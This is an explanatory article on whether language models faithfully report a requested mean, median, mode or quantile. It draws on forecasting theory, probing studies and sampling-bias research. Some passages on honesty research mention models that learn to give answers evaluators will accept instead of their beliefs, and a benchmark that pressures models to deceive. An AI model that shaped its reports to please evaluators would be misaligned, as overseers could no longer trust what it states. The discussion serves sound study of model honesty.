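# Do language models report the statistic they are asked for?

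## What a request for a mean, median, mode or quantile asks for

People often ask large language models about uncertain numbers, such as how many days a building job will take, what a firm will sell next quarter, or how many people a flood will displace. The model usually replies with a single figure. But a forecaster who is unsure gives some probability to a whole range of values, and the standard ways to summarize that range in one figure, such as the mean, median and mode, can give different numbers. Someone who asks a model for the median therefore can't assume that the number it gives is a median, or that the model had a sensible view of the quantity.

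A *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to all possible values of an unknown quantity. A *statistic* is a single number that summarises a probability distribution. The *mean* is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The *median* is the value with half the probability on each side. The *mode* is the most likely value. A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the 0.9 quantile is the 90th percentile and the 0.5 quantile is the median. Two quantiles form a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, called the *nominal level*. For example, the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval.

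### One distribution, several right answers

The mean, median and mode of a symmetric bell curve are equal, so mixing them up doesn't change the answer. Costs, durations and counts rarely have symmetric distributions. They can't fall below zero but can run far above their usual size, which gives their distributions a long tail on the right.

A standard model for such quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If the length of a building job in days is lognormal with median 100 and log standard deviation 1, about two thirds of the probability lies between 37 and 272 days.

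| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 100 × e^(−1) | 37 |
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 100 × e^(1/2) | 165 |
| 75th percentile | 100 × e^(0.674) | 196 |
| 90th percentile | 100 × e^(1.282) | 360 |

All five numbers describe the same belief. A small chance of an enormous overrun pulls up the mean, so the job has a 69% chance of finishing sooner than the mean. It has an 84% chance of taking longer than the mode, its "most likely" duration. With a log standard deviation of 0.1, the mode would be 99 and the mean 100.5, so it would be hard to tell from an experiment on such a narrow quantity which statistic a model had reported.

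Converting a quantity to a logarithm and back preserves its quantiles but generally not its mean. The median of the logarithm, converted back, is still 100. The mean of the logarithm, converted back, is also 100, although the mean of the quantity is 165. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, but the same is not generally true of medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on sales forecasting, gives the example of two independent quantities, each with mean 2 and median 1.678. The means add up to 4, which is the mean of the total. The medians add up to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672. If a model estimates the median for each stage of a project and adds them up, the result is therefore generally not the median for the project.

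### The loss behind each statistic

The mean, median, mode and quantiles are each the best answer under a particular *loss function*, a rule that assigns a penalty, or loss, to each size and direction of error. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss. Gneiting (2010) matches each statistic to its loss function in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the central work on this subject.

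The mean is the answer that minimizes expected squared error. If Y is the unknown quantity and x is the answer, the expected squared error E[(Y − x)²] has slope −2(E[Y] − x), which is zero only where x equals the mean. The median minimizes expected absolute error. Exact-match loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the mode minimizes its expected value, although continuous quantities raise a serious complication, discussed below.

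Quantiles need a loss that treats the two directions of error differently. *Pinball loss* does this. For the α quantile, an answer x and an outcome y, it charges

- α(y − x) if the outcome lies above the answer,
- (1 − α)(x − y) if the outcome lies at or below it.

To see why this produces a quantile, let every unit of underestimate cost c_u and every unit of overestimate cost c_o, and let F(x) be the probability that the quantity ends up at or below x. Now raise the answer by one small unit. With probability 1 − F(x) the outcome lies above the answer, and the increase saves c_u. With probability F(x) it lies below, and the increase adds c_o. Raising the answer pays as long as c_u(1 − F(x)) exceeds c_o F(x). It stops paying where

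F(x) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

So the best answer is the c_u/(c_u + c_o) quantile. When the two costs are equal, this is the median, which also proves the claim about absolute error. If underestimates cost three times as much as overestimates, the best answer is the 0.75 quantile, which for the building job is 196 instead of the median of 100. If they cost nine times as much, the best answer is the 0.9 quantile, which is 360.

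In a *loss-weighted* answer like this, the costs determine which point on the forecaster's distribution is reported, but they don't change the distribution. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of electricity grid operators sizing their reserves, where the ratio of costs determines the right quantile. The same calculation applies to a shop deciding how much stock to order. 196 is an honest answer if the user asked for a number to plan around and said what delays cost, but it is wrong if the user asked for the median, however prudent it looks.

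The table below works out how four answers fare in the building example.

| Answer | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Chance of landing within 5 days | Mean cost, underestimates 3 per day, overestimates 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (mode) | 251 | 132 | 6.6% | 393 |
| 100 (median) | 226 | 113 | 4.0% | 290 |
| 165 (mean) | 216 | 126 | 2.1% | 253 |
| 196 (75th percentile) | 218 | 140 | 1.6% | 249 |

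A different statistic does best in each column, but some of the margins are small. Under three-to-one costs, the mean does almost as well as the 75th percentile (253 against 249), so it would take many scored forecasts to distinguish a model that reports the mean from one that reports the 75th percentile.

Absolute percentage error divides the miss by the outcome, so overestimating a small outcome produces a very large error. Gneiting shows that the best answer under this measure is the median of a reweighted distribution that gives extra weight to small values. For the building job, that median is 37. Dividing by the forecast instead makes the best answer 272. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* finds the same pattern in stock price forecasts. Methods of combining analysts' estimates that always came out low generally scored better on percentage measures, and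 those that came out high ranked better on relative measures.

### Why "a forecast" is an incomplete request

Gneiting argues from these pairings that the practice of asking for "a forecast" and then grading it with whatever error measure is customary is not meaningful, because the request doesn't specify which number would count as right.

He simulates a volatile asset price with three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05, without using any information about the day's price. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. But the pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and on absolute percentage error, by a factor of about eighteen.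 The optimist has the lowest error relative to the forecast.

The statistician knew enough, but she reported means, which are the best answer under only one of the four measures. The median price in this simulation is only 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who tailors each answer to the measure in use reduces the absolute error to 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

Gneiting offers two ways to make the request precise. The person asking can disclose the scoring rule in advance, so that the forecaster can work out the best answer under it. Or the person can name a statistic and grade the answer with a loss that matches it. He notes that the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. No single set of estimates can be optimal for both. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing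 the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, found that economic forecasters who get no guidance on which statistic to report summarise their distributions in different ways.

If a prompt asks a language model for a "best estimate" of the building job, 37, 100 and 165 are all defensible answers. If the experimenter then scores the answers by absolute error, a model that gave the mean looks worse than one that gave the median, but the difference isn't evidence that it knew less. An experiment can show that a model gave the wrong statistic only if the prompt names the statistic or the penalty.

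The statistic a request names may not be a useful one. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) gives the example of a product that sells on few days. Its median daily demand is zero, so a forecast of zero every day is the correct median but does not help the shop.

### Elicitability, and the trouble with the mode

Gneiting's second remedy requires a loss function that matches the named statistic. A statistic is *elicitable* if some loss function has its lowest expected value at that statistic, and nowhere else, for every distribution under consideration. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. For example, a quantity that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does a quantity that is certain to be 10. If a loss function makes "0" the best answer in both cases, it also makes "0" the best answer for a coin flip between 0 and 10, because the expected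 loss for the coin flip is the average of the losses in those two cases. The variance of the coin flip is 25, so no loss function makes the variance the best answer in all three cases.

The mode passes that mixture test but still fails for continuous quantities. Exact-match loss works for a quantity with separate possible values, such as the winner of an election, because the expected loss of an answer is one minus its probability, so the most likely value has the lowest expected loss. For a continuous quantity, the probability of hitting any exact value is zero, so every answer has an expected loss of 1.

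Accepting near misses changes which answer scores best. Gneiting points out that a tolerance rewards the midpoint of the window that contains the most probability. For the building job, the best answer is 37 days with a tolerance of 5 days either way, and 62 days with a tolerance of 50. With a tolerance of a factor of two either way, a rule he discusses from research on survival times, the best answer is 100 days, which is the median.

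Gneiting did not know whether some other loss might reward the mode exactly. In 2014 Heinrich proved that none does if the distribution can have any density. The proof relied on distributions with a tall spike that holds almost no probability, which real quantities arguably don't have. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, answered that objection by proving the result for smooth densities with a single peak.

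The argument that no loss rewards reporting the mode starts from a nearly flat distribution over some interval, with a slight peak at a point a. If a loss did reward the mode, a would have a lower expected loss than any other point b in the interval. If the peak were at b instead, the order would reverse. As both distributions are flattened, they approach the same uniform distribution, so in the limit a and b must have equal expected loss. This holds for every interval that contains both points, and a few further steps show that the loss is the same for a and b whatever the outcome, so it can't reward one answer over another. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) also shows that eliciting a few other statistics and computing the mode from them fails.

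No score computed from outcomes can therefore reliably train a model to report the mode of a continuous quantity, or rank models on how well they do it. Calibration tests can check a 90th percentile by counting how many outcomes fall below it, and a mean by seeing whether the errors average out to zero. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler show that the mode has no equivalent check. Rounding to whole days makes the quantity discrete, so exact-match loss can be used again, but even the best answer for the building job would then be right only about 7 times in 1,000.

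### Scoring whole distributions

A forecaster can also report the full distribution. This can be scored with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster its best score, on average, for reporting what it believes. The usual choice for numbers is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). It is the squared difference between F(x), the stated probability that the quantity is at most x, and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, integrated over all x. This equals twice the pinball loss averaged over every quantile level, so CRPS in effect scores all the quantiles at once.

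The average in that definition is taken over the distribution the forecaster believes, which may not be the true one. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) points out that the formal guarantee of honest forecasting holds only for a forecaster who knows the true distribution with certainty. When forecasts are imperfect, proper scores penalize some errors more than others. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve and two forecasts have the right mean, but one has half the true variance and the other has double. CRPS gives the narrow forecast the better score, while logarithmic loss (the negative log of the density at the outcome) gives the wide one the better score. Someone who selects models by CRPS may therefore end up with overconfident ones, even if no model has misreported anything.

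*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model's 90th percentiles are calibrated, 90% of outcomes fall below them. For prediction intervals, calibration is measured by *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Calibrated 90% intervals have coverage near 90%. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, and little can be inferred from it about any one of them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

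### Data, a stated distribution, or a belief

A request for a mean or median can refer to data in the prompt, such as a list of 200 delivery times. It can also refer to a stated distribution, as in "a lognormal with median 100 and log standard deviation 1; what is its mean?", or to the model's own belief about something unknown, as in "give your median for how long this job will take".

When a question supplies data or states a distribution, the requested statistic can be calculated and compared with the model's answer. If a model writes 165 for the median of the stated lognormal, it has very probably computed the mean. A question about the model's beliefs can't be checked this way, because the right answer is a statistic of the model's own predictive distribution, which nobody can look up. A *faithful report* equals the requested statistic of that distribution, whether or not the distribution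 is right, whereas an accurate report matches the world.

Research on AI honesty makes the same distinction for statements of fact. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and they treat honesty as separate from truthfulness. Yona and colleagues call the errors a model makes while genuinely confident "honest mistakes".

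When the answer is a number, a wrong belief and an unfaithful report can look the same from outside. Suppose that building jobs follow a lognormal distribution with median 100 and log standard deviation 1, and that two models, asked for the 90th percentile, both answer 196. Model A has the correct distribution but has reported its 75th percentile, so its report is unfaithful. Model B also has the median at 100, but its distribution is too narrow, with a log standard deviation of about 0.53. The 90th percentile of that distribution is 196, so Model B has reported a wrong belief faithfully. Over many such jobs, a quarter of outcomes will exceed 196 whichever model gave the answer, so counting outcomes can't distinguish the two failures. But Model A needs a clearer request or better reporting, whereas Model B needs a better understanding of building jobs.

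The errors can also cancel out. If Model B's answer had been 360, it would look perfect when compared with outcomes, even though 360 is above the 99th percentile of the model's own distribution.

Telling A from B requires some evidence about the belief apart from the answer, and researchers disagree on what should count. Yona and colleagues treat a model's uncertainty as its tendency to give conflicting answers when asked again. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, takes the answer to a neutral question as the belief, checks that it is consistent, and compares it with the model's answer under pressure to deceive. Both methods need some care when applied to quantiles. A model might give 100 days as its median every time, with no conflict between answers, while assigning substantial probability to values from 20 to 500 days. The answer to a neutral question is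 also a report, so it might already be the wrong statistic.

Better feedback does not remove the problem either. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that has learned to predict which answers its evaluators will accept gets the same feedback as one that reports its beliefs. Yona and colleagues are more hopeful, since a faithful answer only has to match something already inside the model. The two positions are compatible, because a faithful model may well be possible even if training on outcomes is not a sure way to get one. Pinball loss would reward Model B for writing 360, but unless training also widened B's distribution, that answer would be accurate but unfaithful to the distribution.

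## The number a model writes compared with its own distribution

To check whether a report is faithful, a researcher needs some information about the predictive distribution behind it. Language models seem to provide this, because they calculate a probability for every piece of text they might write next, and those probabilities imply a distribution over numbers. Researchers can compare its mean, median and quantiles with what the model writes, but they disagree about whether this distribution is the model's belief about the quantity.

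### How a model assigns probabilities to numbers

A language model writes in *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure then chooses one. The probability of a complete number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a model with one token per digit, the probability of 25 is the probability that the number starts with 2, times the probability that 5 comes after the 2, times the probability that the number then ends.

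In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities to forecast with GPT-3 and LLaMA-2. They wrote out past values as digits and let the model continue the series. Each further digit splits the range of possible values into ten, so the probabilities of a few digits can describe a distribution with a long tail or several peaks. Their point forecast was the median of 20 sampled continuations.

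Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, trained small networks from scratch to write numbers this way. The standard training loss for language models ignores numerical distance, so if the right digit is 3, it penalizes probability placed on 4 as much as probability placed on 9. The networks still did about as well as ordinary regression methods on tables of data, and they also learned the shapes of distributions. Adding digits reduces one part of the error in the learned distribution but increases another. With k binary digits and N training examples, the first part shrinks like 2^(−2k) because the ranges get narrower, and the second grows like 2^k/N because fewer examples fall into each range. For one bell curve and 16,384 examples, about five binary digits gave the lowest error.

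### Greedy decoding and the mode

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. It is a cheap way to look for the mode, but it can miss.

Suppose a model that writes one digit per token gives 25 a probability of 0.35. The numbers 10 to 19 have a total probability of 0.40, and the most likely of them is 14, at 0.05. The numbers 30 to 39 share the remaining 0.25 equally. The first digit is then 1 with probability 0.40, 2 with probability 0.35 and 3 with probability 0.25. Greedy decoding picks 1, then 4, the most likely digit after 1. The model therefore writes 14, although 25 is seven times as probable.

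| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 14 |
| Mode | 25 |
| Median | 25 |
| Mean | 23.2 |
| 90th percentile | 35 |

The greedy answer depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If each two-digit number were a single token, greedy decoding would produce 25 from the same distribution. *Beam search*, which keeps several partial answers at each step, would also find 25 if it kept two.

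Lowering the *temperature* shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, but it doesn't help. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results. In the example, this raises the chance of an answer in the teens from 40% to 46% and leaves the chance of 25 almost unchanged. At a temperature of 1, a single answer is a random draw from the model's distribution rather than a summary of it.

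A greedy answer can match the median by coincidence. Suppose a model's token probabilities exactly matched the lognormal distribution for the building job in the previous section, in whole days and with one token per digit. Greedy decoding would produce 100, which is the median, whereas the mode is 37. The answer starts with 10 because 1 is the most likely first digit and 0 is the most likely digit to follow it. An experimenter who saw only the answer 100 might conclude that the model reports medians. But if the median were 80 days, greedy decoding would produce 10, because after "10" the number is more likely to end than to continue with any particular digit.

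### Computing the statistic from samples

If the greedy answer is a poor summary, a user can sample many answers and compute the right statistic from them. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) uses Gneiting's pairings to choose the statistic, taking the mean of the sampled answers for squared error and the median for absolute error. In the paper's illustration, a model reading a product review assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. The mode is five stars, but the median, three stars, has the lowest expected absolute error.

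They tested this on Google's PaLM-2 models with 16 samples per question, weighted to favour the more probable answers. On a task that involved scoring the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, using the mean of the samples reduced root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 in the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 in the largest. On Amazon star ratings, using the median reduced the largest model's mean absolute error only from 0.294 to 0.291. The gains were bigger for the older FLAN-T5 models, where error on the similarity task fell from 2.102 to 1.508 in the small version. The benefit shrank as models grew, sometimes alongside narrower output distributions, and the choice of statistic hardly matters when nearly all the probability is on one answer.

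Language models that grade other models' writing show the same pattern. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked four models for scores from 1 to 9 and compared the mean of the score probabilities with the most likely score. The mean agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored texts one at a time, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. About 3.7 of those 4 points came from breaking ties, so the gain isn't good evidence that the mean summarizes the judge's assessment better. The most likely score produced a tie in 17% of pairs, each counted as half right, and the mean picked the better text in 72% of those pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores computed from the distribution usually beat a single decoded score.

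Song and Bahri point out that when numbers can have any length, a model may give a tiny probability to an enormous number, and one such sample can badly distort the mean. If the model in the worked example wrote 25,000 once in a thousand answers, its mean would rise from 23 to about 48, but its median would stay at 25.

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Probing LLM World Models* when they asked ten models to guess quantities such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, how many vehicles Ford would sell in a quarter, and what share of the vote Kamala Harris would win in each US state. Each model reasoned step by step and answered each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. On all three sets of questions, the median of the 30 answers was the most accurate summary or tied for most accurate. The table gives average errors on the 15 questions about marbles, coins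 and sweets, as multiples of the true value.

| Model | Median | Most common answer | Mean | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |

The huge errors for the mean come from a few absurd answers. The medians aren't impressive either, since answering zero to every question would score exactly 1.00, the same as GPT-4. All ten models are also old, and a follow-up on the 2025 German election found a less consistent benefit. The study is still useful here because it separates error in what a model can estimate from error caused by choosing one answer. Llama 3.1 70B's greedy answers were on average 13 times as far off as its medians, so much of the greedy error came from choosing one answer.

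In these experiments, the researchers computed the mean or median themselves instead of asking the model to state it. The results therefore show that a summary computed from a model's outputs can be better than its greedy answer, but not whether the model would write that summary if asked.

### Reading the statistic from inside the model

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for the statistics inside the model before it had written any digits. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small separate network that learns to predict a property from hidden states. If a probe succeeds on new prompts, the hidden states contain information about that property.

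Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that uses one token per digit. They generated about 66,000 short series from sine waves, other curves and random noise, each with 3 to 40 values of size up to 10,000. The prompt was the series as text, which the model had to continue. For each series they recorded the greedy answer and 100 sampled answers. They then trained probes to predict the greedy answer, the sample mean and the sample median from the hidden states of the last eight layers. Each probe first predicted the order of magnitude and then estimated the value at that scale.

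The probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.006 for both the model's mean and its median, and 0.015 for its greedy answer. Guessing the average of the input series gave errors of 0.035 for the mean and 0.065 for the greedy answer. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer is harder to predict because it is a by-product of choosing digits one at a time, not a direct function of the distribution. The worked example above fits that explanation, since a small change in the first digit's probabilities could change the answer from 14 to 25.

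Another set of probes was trained to predict seven quantiles, using pinball loss against the model's own samples. Their 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of those samples, depending on the scale of the data, and their 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7%. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and slightly worse for Phi-3.5-mini, whose 90% intervals contained 87% to 89%. This coverage is measured against what the model would write, so an interval could have perfect coverage and still miss the true value.

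The outer quantiles were much less accurate than the coverage figures suggest. On the series between −1 and 1, the average error was 0.05 for the median but 0.40 for the 95th percentile and about 0.6 for the 97.5th. The probes also transferred poorly to new kinds of data. On real series such as airline passengers and births, the coverage of 90% intervals was 88.5% when the probe had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% on new datasets, and 67.7% when it had trained only on synthetic curves. Each probe works for only one model and needs access to that model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems.

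Even with those limits, the results suggest that if a model like Llama-2-7B gave a poor median on request, missing information would probably not be the cause. Its hidden states contained information about the centre and spread of its answers before it wrote a digit. But Piskorz and colleagues never asked it for a median in words. Their trained probe may have calculated a median that the model itself had not calculated or had no way to express in a sentence. The probe's two-step design also gave 33% to 42% less error than a plain network trained on the same hidden states, so a failed probe would not have shown that the information was absent.

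### Whether token probabilities are beliefs

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that it is a mistake to treat the distribution of a model's answers as its view of the quantity, as all of these methods do. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates text should write "heads" as often as people do in that context, which may not be 70%. A model that tries to predict the toss correctly should write "heads" every time. Only a model asked for the probability should report 70%, and it should do so by writing the number. Token probabilities equal the model's beliefs about the coin only if it picks its answer at random in proportion to those beliefs, and training for correct answers does not reward this.

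For numerical questions, this means that the prompt determines what the token probabilities describe. If the prompt asks how long the building job will take, the distribution covers possible durations, perhaps distorted by a preference for the best guess. If it asks for the 90th percentile, the distribution covers possible reports of that percentile. A faithful model with the lognormal belief would put nearly all its probability on 360, so the mean, median and mode of its answers would all be 360. Greedy decoding therefore picks an approximate mode of the answers to the user's question, which may differ from the mode of the model's beliefs.

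The same argument undermines the use of repeated answers to measure confidence. Wagner and Abend apply it to a 2024 study by Yona and colleagues that treated the probability of an answer as the model's intrinsic confidence. A model that is unsure of someone's birth date should still give the same date every time if no other date is more likely. Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for it, though they accept that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated.

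Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that reading token probabilities directly is more faithful than asking a model about them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites this as the main objection to its own use of stated distributions. Wagner and Abend reply that the two methods measure different things, so a difference between their results is not a defect.

The best evidence for the token probabilities comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each of many trivia and maths questions, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. *Base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When 70% of the samples agreed on an answer, it was right about 70% of the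 time. This held for models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Their explanation is that training should correct a base model's miscalibration if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. A model that put 70% on its top answers but was right only 60% of the time could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability away from them. The explanation doesn't cover models trained to maximise a reward, and many of the assistant models they tested were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Gruver and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that GPT-4's forecasts were less well calibrated than GPT-3's.

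These results largely fit Wagner and Abend's account. Sampled answers from a base model carry information about how likely it is to be right, but assistant training pushes the distribution towards best guesses, so the spread of a chatbot's answers probably understates its uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues studied questions with one correct answer, so their results don't show that a base model's samples have the right spread for a quantity such as how long a building job will take.

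### Habits in writing and sampling numbers

Token probabilities also reflect biases unrelated to the quantity. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that small digits are more common than large ones in a training corpus, in line with Benford's law. The study then tested models on seven kinds of numerical task in which each digit was correct equally often, and Mistral-7B still produced small digits too often.

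Models also fail to produce a requested spread even when the prompt states the distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3 and Gemini models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, for one random value at a time from simple uniform and bell-curve distributions. The answers failed every statistical test. The models' written reasoning described the distributions correctly, but their samples clustered on numbers such as 7 and 42. Assistant training seems to make this worse. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while its base version put at most 14% on any digit.

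Other studies also found that models' samples don't match the distribution they were asked for. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test when they drew values one at a time. Asked for heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, they produced standard deviations of about 1 to 6 cm. With that spread, the 90th percentile would be between 1.3 and 7.7 cm above the mean instead of 12.8 cm. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B was good at recognising which biased coin had produced a set of flips, but its own simulated flips came up "1" too often. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models had to answer "1" with a stated probability. As that probability rose, their first answers switched abruptly from almost never being "1" to almost always being "1".

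These failures in random sampling show that a model can represent a distribution correctly while its samples are far too narrow. If such a model stated the correct 90th percentile, a comparison with its samples would wrongly suggest that the stated number was too high. The failures don't carry over directly to repeated questions about an unknown quantity, because asking for a random draw is a different task.

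### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the final token probabilities mean. Suppose a model estimating how long a job will take has a 60% chance of reasoning its way to 60 days and a 40% chance of reaching 200. Once it has written out its reasoning, it will put almost all its probability on the number it reached, even though the distribution of its possible answers has a mean of 116 days and a median of 60.

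The probability of an answer is really an average over everything the model might have written first:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning).

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses this formula to explain why the probability of one complete response is the wrong measure of confidence in its answer. The sum covers too many texts to calculate, so researchers sample complete responses, including the reasoning, and count how often each answer appears.

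Wang and colleagues measured the narrowing in their judge models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 after a brief explanation. The mean score's accuracy advantage over the most likely score fell from 4.0 to 2.3 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning could also distort the sampled answers. When base models reasoned before answering school maths problems, the majority answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples agreed with it. Some of the disagreement came from slips in individual lines of reasoning rather than uncertainty about the answer.

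### Comparing stated and sampled statistics

Direct comparisons between what a model states and what it samples mostly concern confidence in an answer, not medians or intervals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and internal probes in open-weight models. The three did not behave like measures of one underlying quantity. Stated confidence changed with the format of the request. Agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but took roughly ten times as much compute.

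Small models are especially bad at stating their confidence accurately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found separate internal directions for how likely an answer is to be correct and for the confidence the model will state. A model with that structure could have a reasonable internal estimate and still write a different one.

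The stated number isn't always a worse measure of the model's belief than its token probabilities, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced stated confidence to an internal evaluation that forms while the model writes its answer. That evaluation explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not. For intervals, however, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that using token probabilities directly reduced overconfidence at high confidence levels. So when the two disagree, there is no general rule for which is closer to the model's belief.

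*Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models to be consistent in this respect. It proposes a test that scores a model's stated confidence against how often the model's repeated answers are correct. A similar test would work for quantiles, and it wouldn't need the true answers. A researcher could ask a model many times how long a job will take, ask separately for the 90th percentile, and score the stated number by its pinball loss against the sampled durations. The loss is lowest when the stated number equals the 90th percentile of the samples. Piskorz and colleagues trained their quantile probes on the same loss, so a researcher could compare a written answer directly with a probe's.

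This test could in principle distinguish the two models from the previous section that both answer 196. If samples reflected beliefs, the samples' 90th percentile would be near 360 for Model A and near 196 for Model B. A hundred samples would be enough, since the estimate for Model A would usually fall between about 260 and 500. But if assistant training had narrowed Model A's samples until their 90th percentile was also 196, the test would wrongly count its answer as faithful, and the evidence on narrow sampling makes this kind of error likely. A match between stated and sampled quantiles is therefore weak evidence of a faithful report unless something else, such as a question with a known distribution, shows that the model's samples have the right spread.

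## Experiments in which the right answer is known

If a prompt supplies the data or states the distribution, a wrong answer can't come from ignorance of the world. The model has either miscalculated or reported a different statistic. But the uncertainty in these experiments comes from the prompt, not from the model. A model that always finds the median of a supplied list might still give the mean or the most likely value when asked for the median length of a building job.

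### Statistics of a supplied list

Suppose a prompt lists ten delivery times in days: 9, 3, 46, 5, 2, 14, 3, 8, 6, 4. The median is 5.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in sorted order. If the list is well chosen, the experimenter can often tell from a wrong answer which mistake the model made.

| Answer when asked for the median | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | Correct |
| 10 | Gave the mean |
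| 3 | Gave the mode |
| 8 | Averaged the middle two values without sorting the list |
| 5 or 6 | Took one of the two middle values instead of their average |

Percentiles are harder to mark because there are several rules for calculating them from a short list. The 90th percentile of these times is 14 if the rule is to take the ninth of the ten sorted values. Two common interpolation rules give 17.2 and 42.8. An experimenter who doesn't specify a rule may mark a correct answer as wrong.

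In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, including finding the mean, median and mode of a list. Each list had 8, 16, 32 or 64 whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The prompts defined each statistic, so the terms were unambiguous. Averaged over all 14 tasks, GPT-4.1 got 90% right, GPT-4o 88%, Llama-3.1-70B 75% and Llama-3.1-8B 49%. In a separate test of reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3 reached 97%.

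These averages are consistent with many errors on any one statistic. A model that scored 97% overall could have got only 58% of the medians right if it made no mistakes on the other 13 tasks.

The scoring method also makes it hard to identify the confusions in the table above. The program that extracts answers rejects any mean or median that equals a number in the list, on the assumption that the model is repeating its input. But every list has an even number of entries, so the program also rejects the answer of a model that picks one of the two middle values.

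The mode task has a different flaw. If the program draws the numbers at random, as the paper describes, about three quarters of the lists contain no repeated number. Under the paper's definition, every number in such a list is a mode, so a model can answer correctly without counting.

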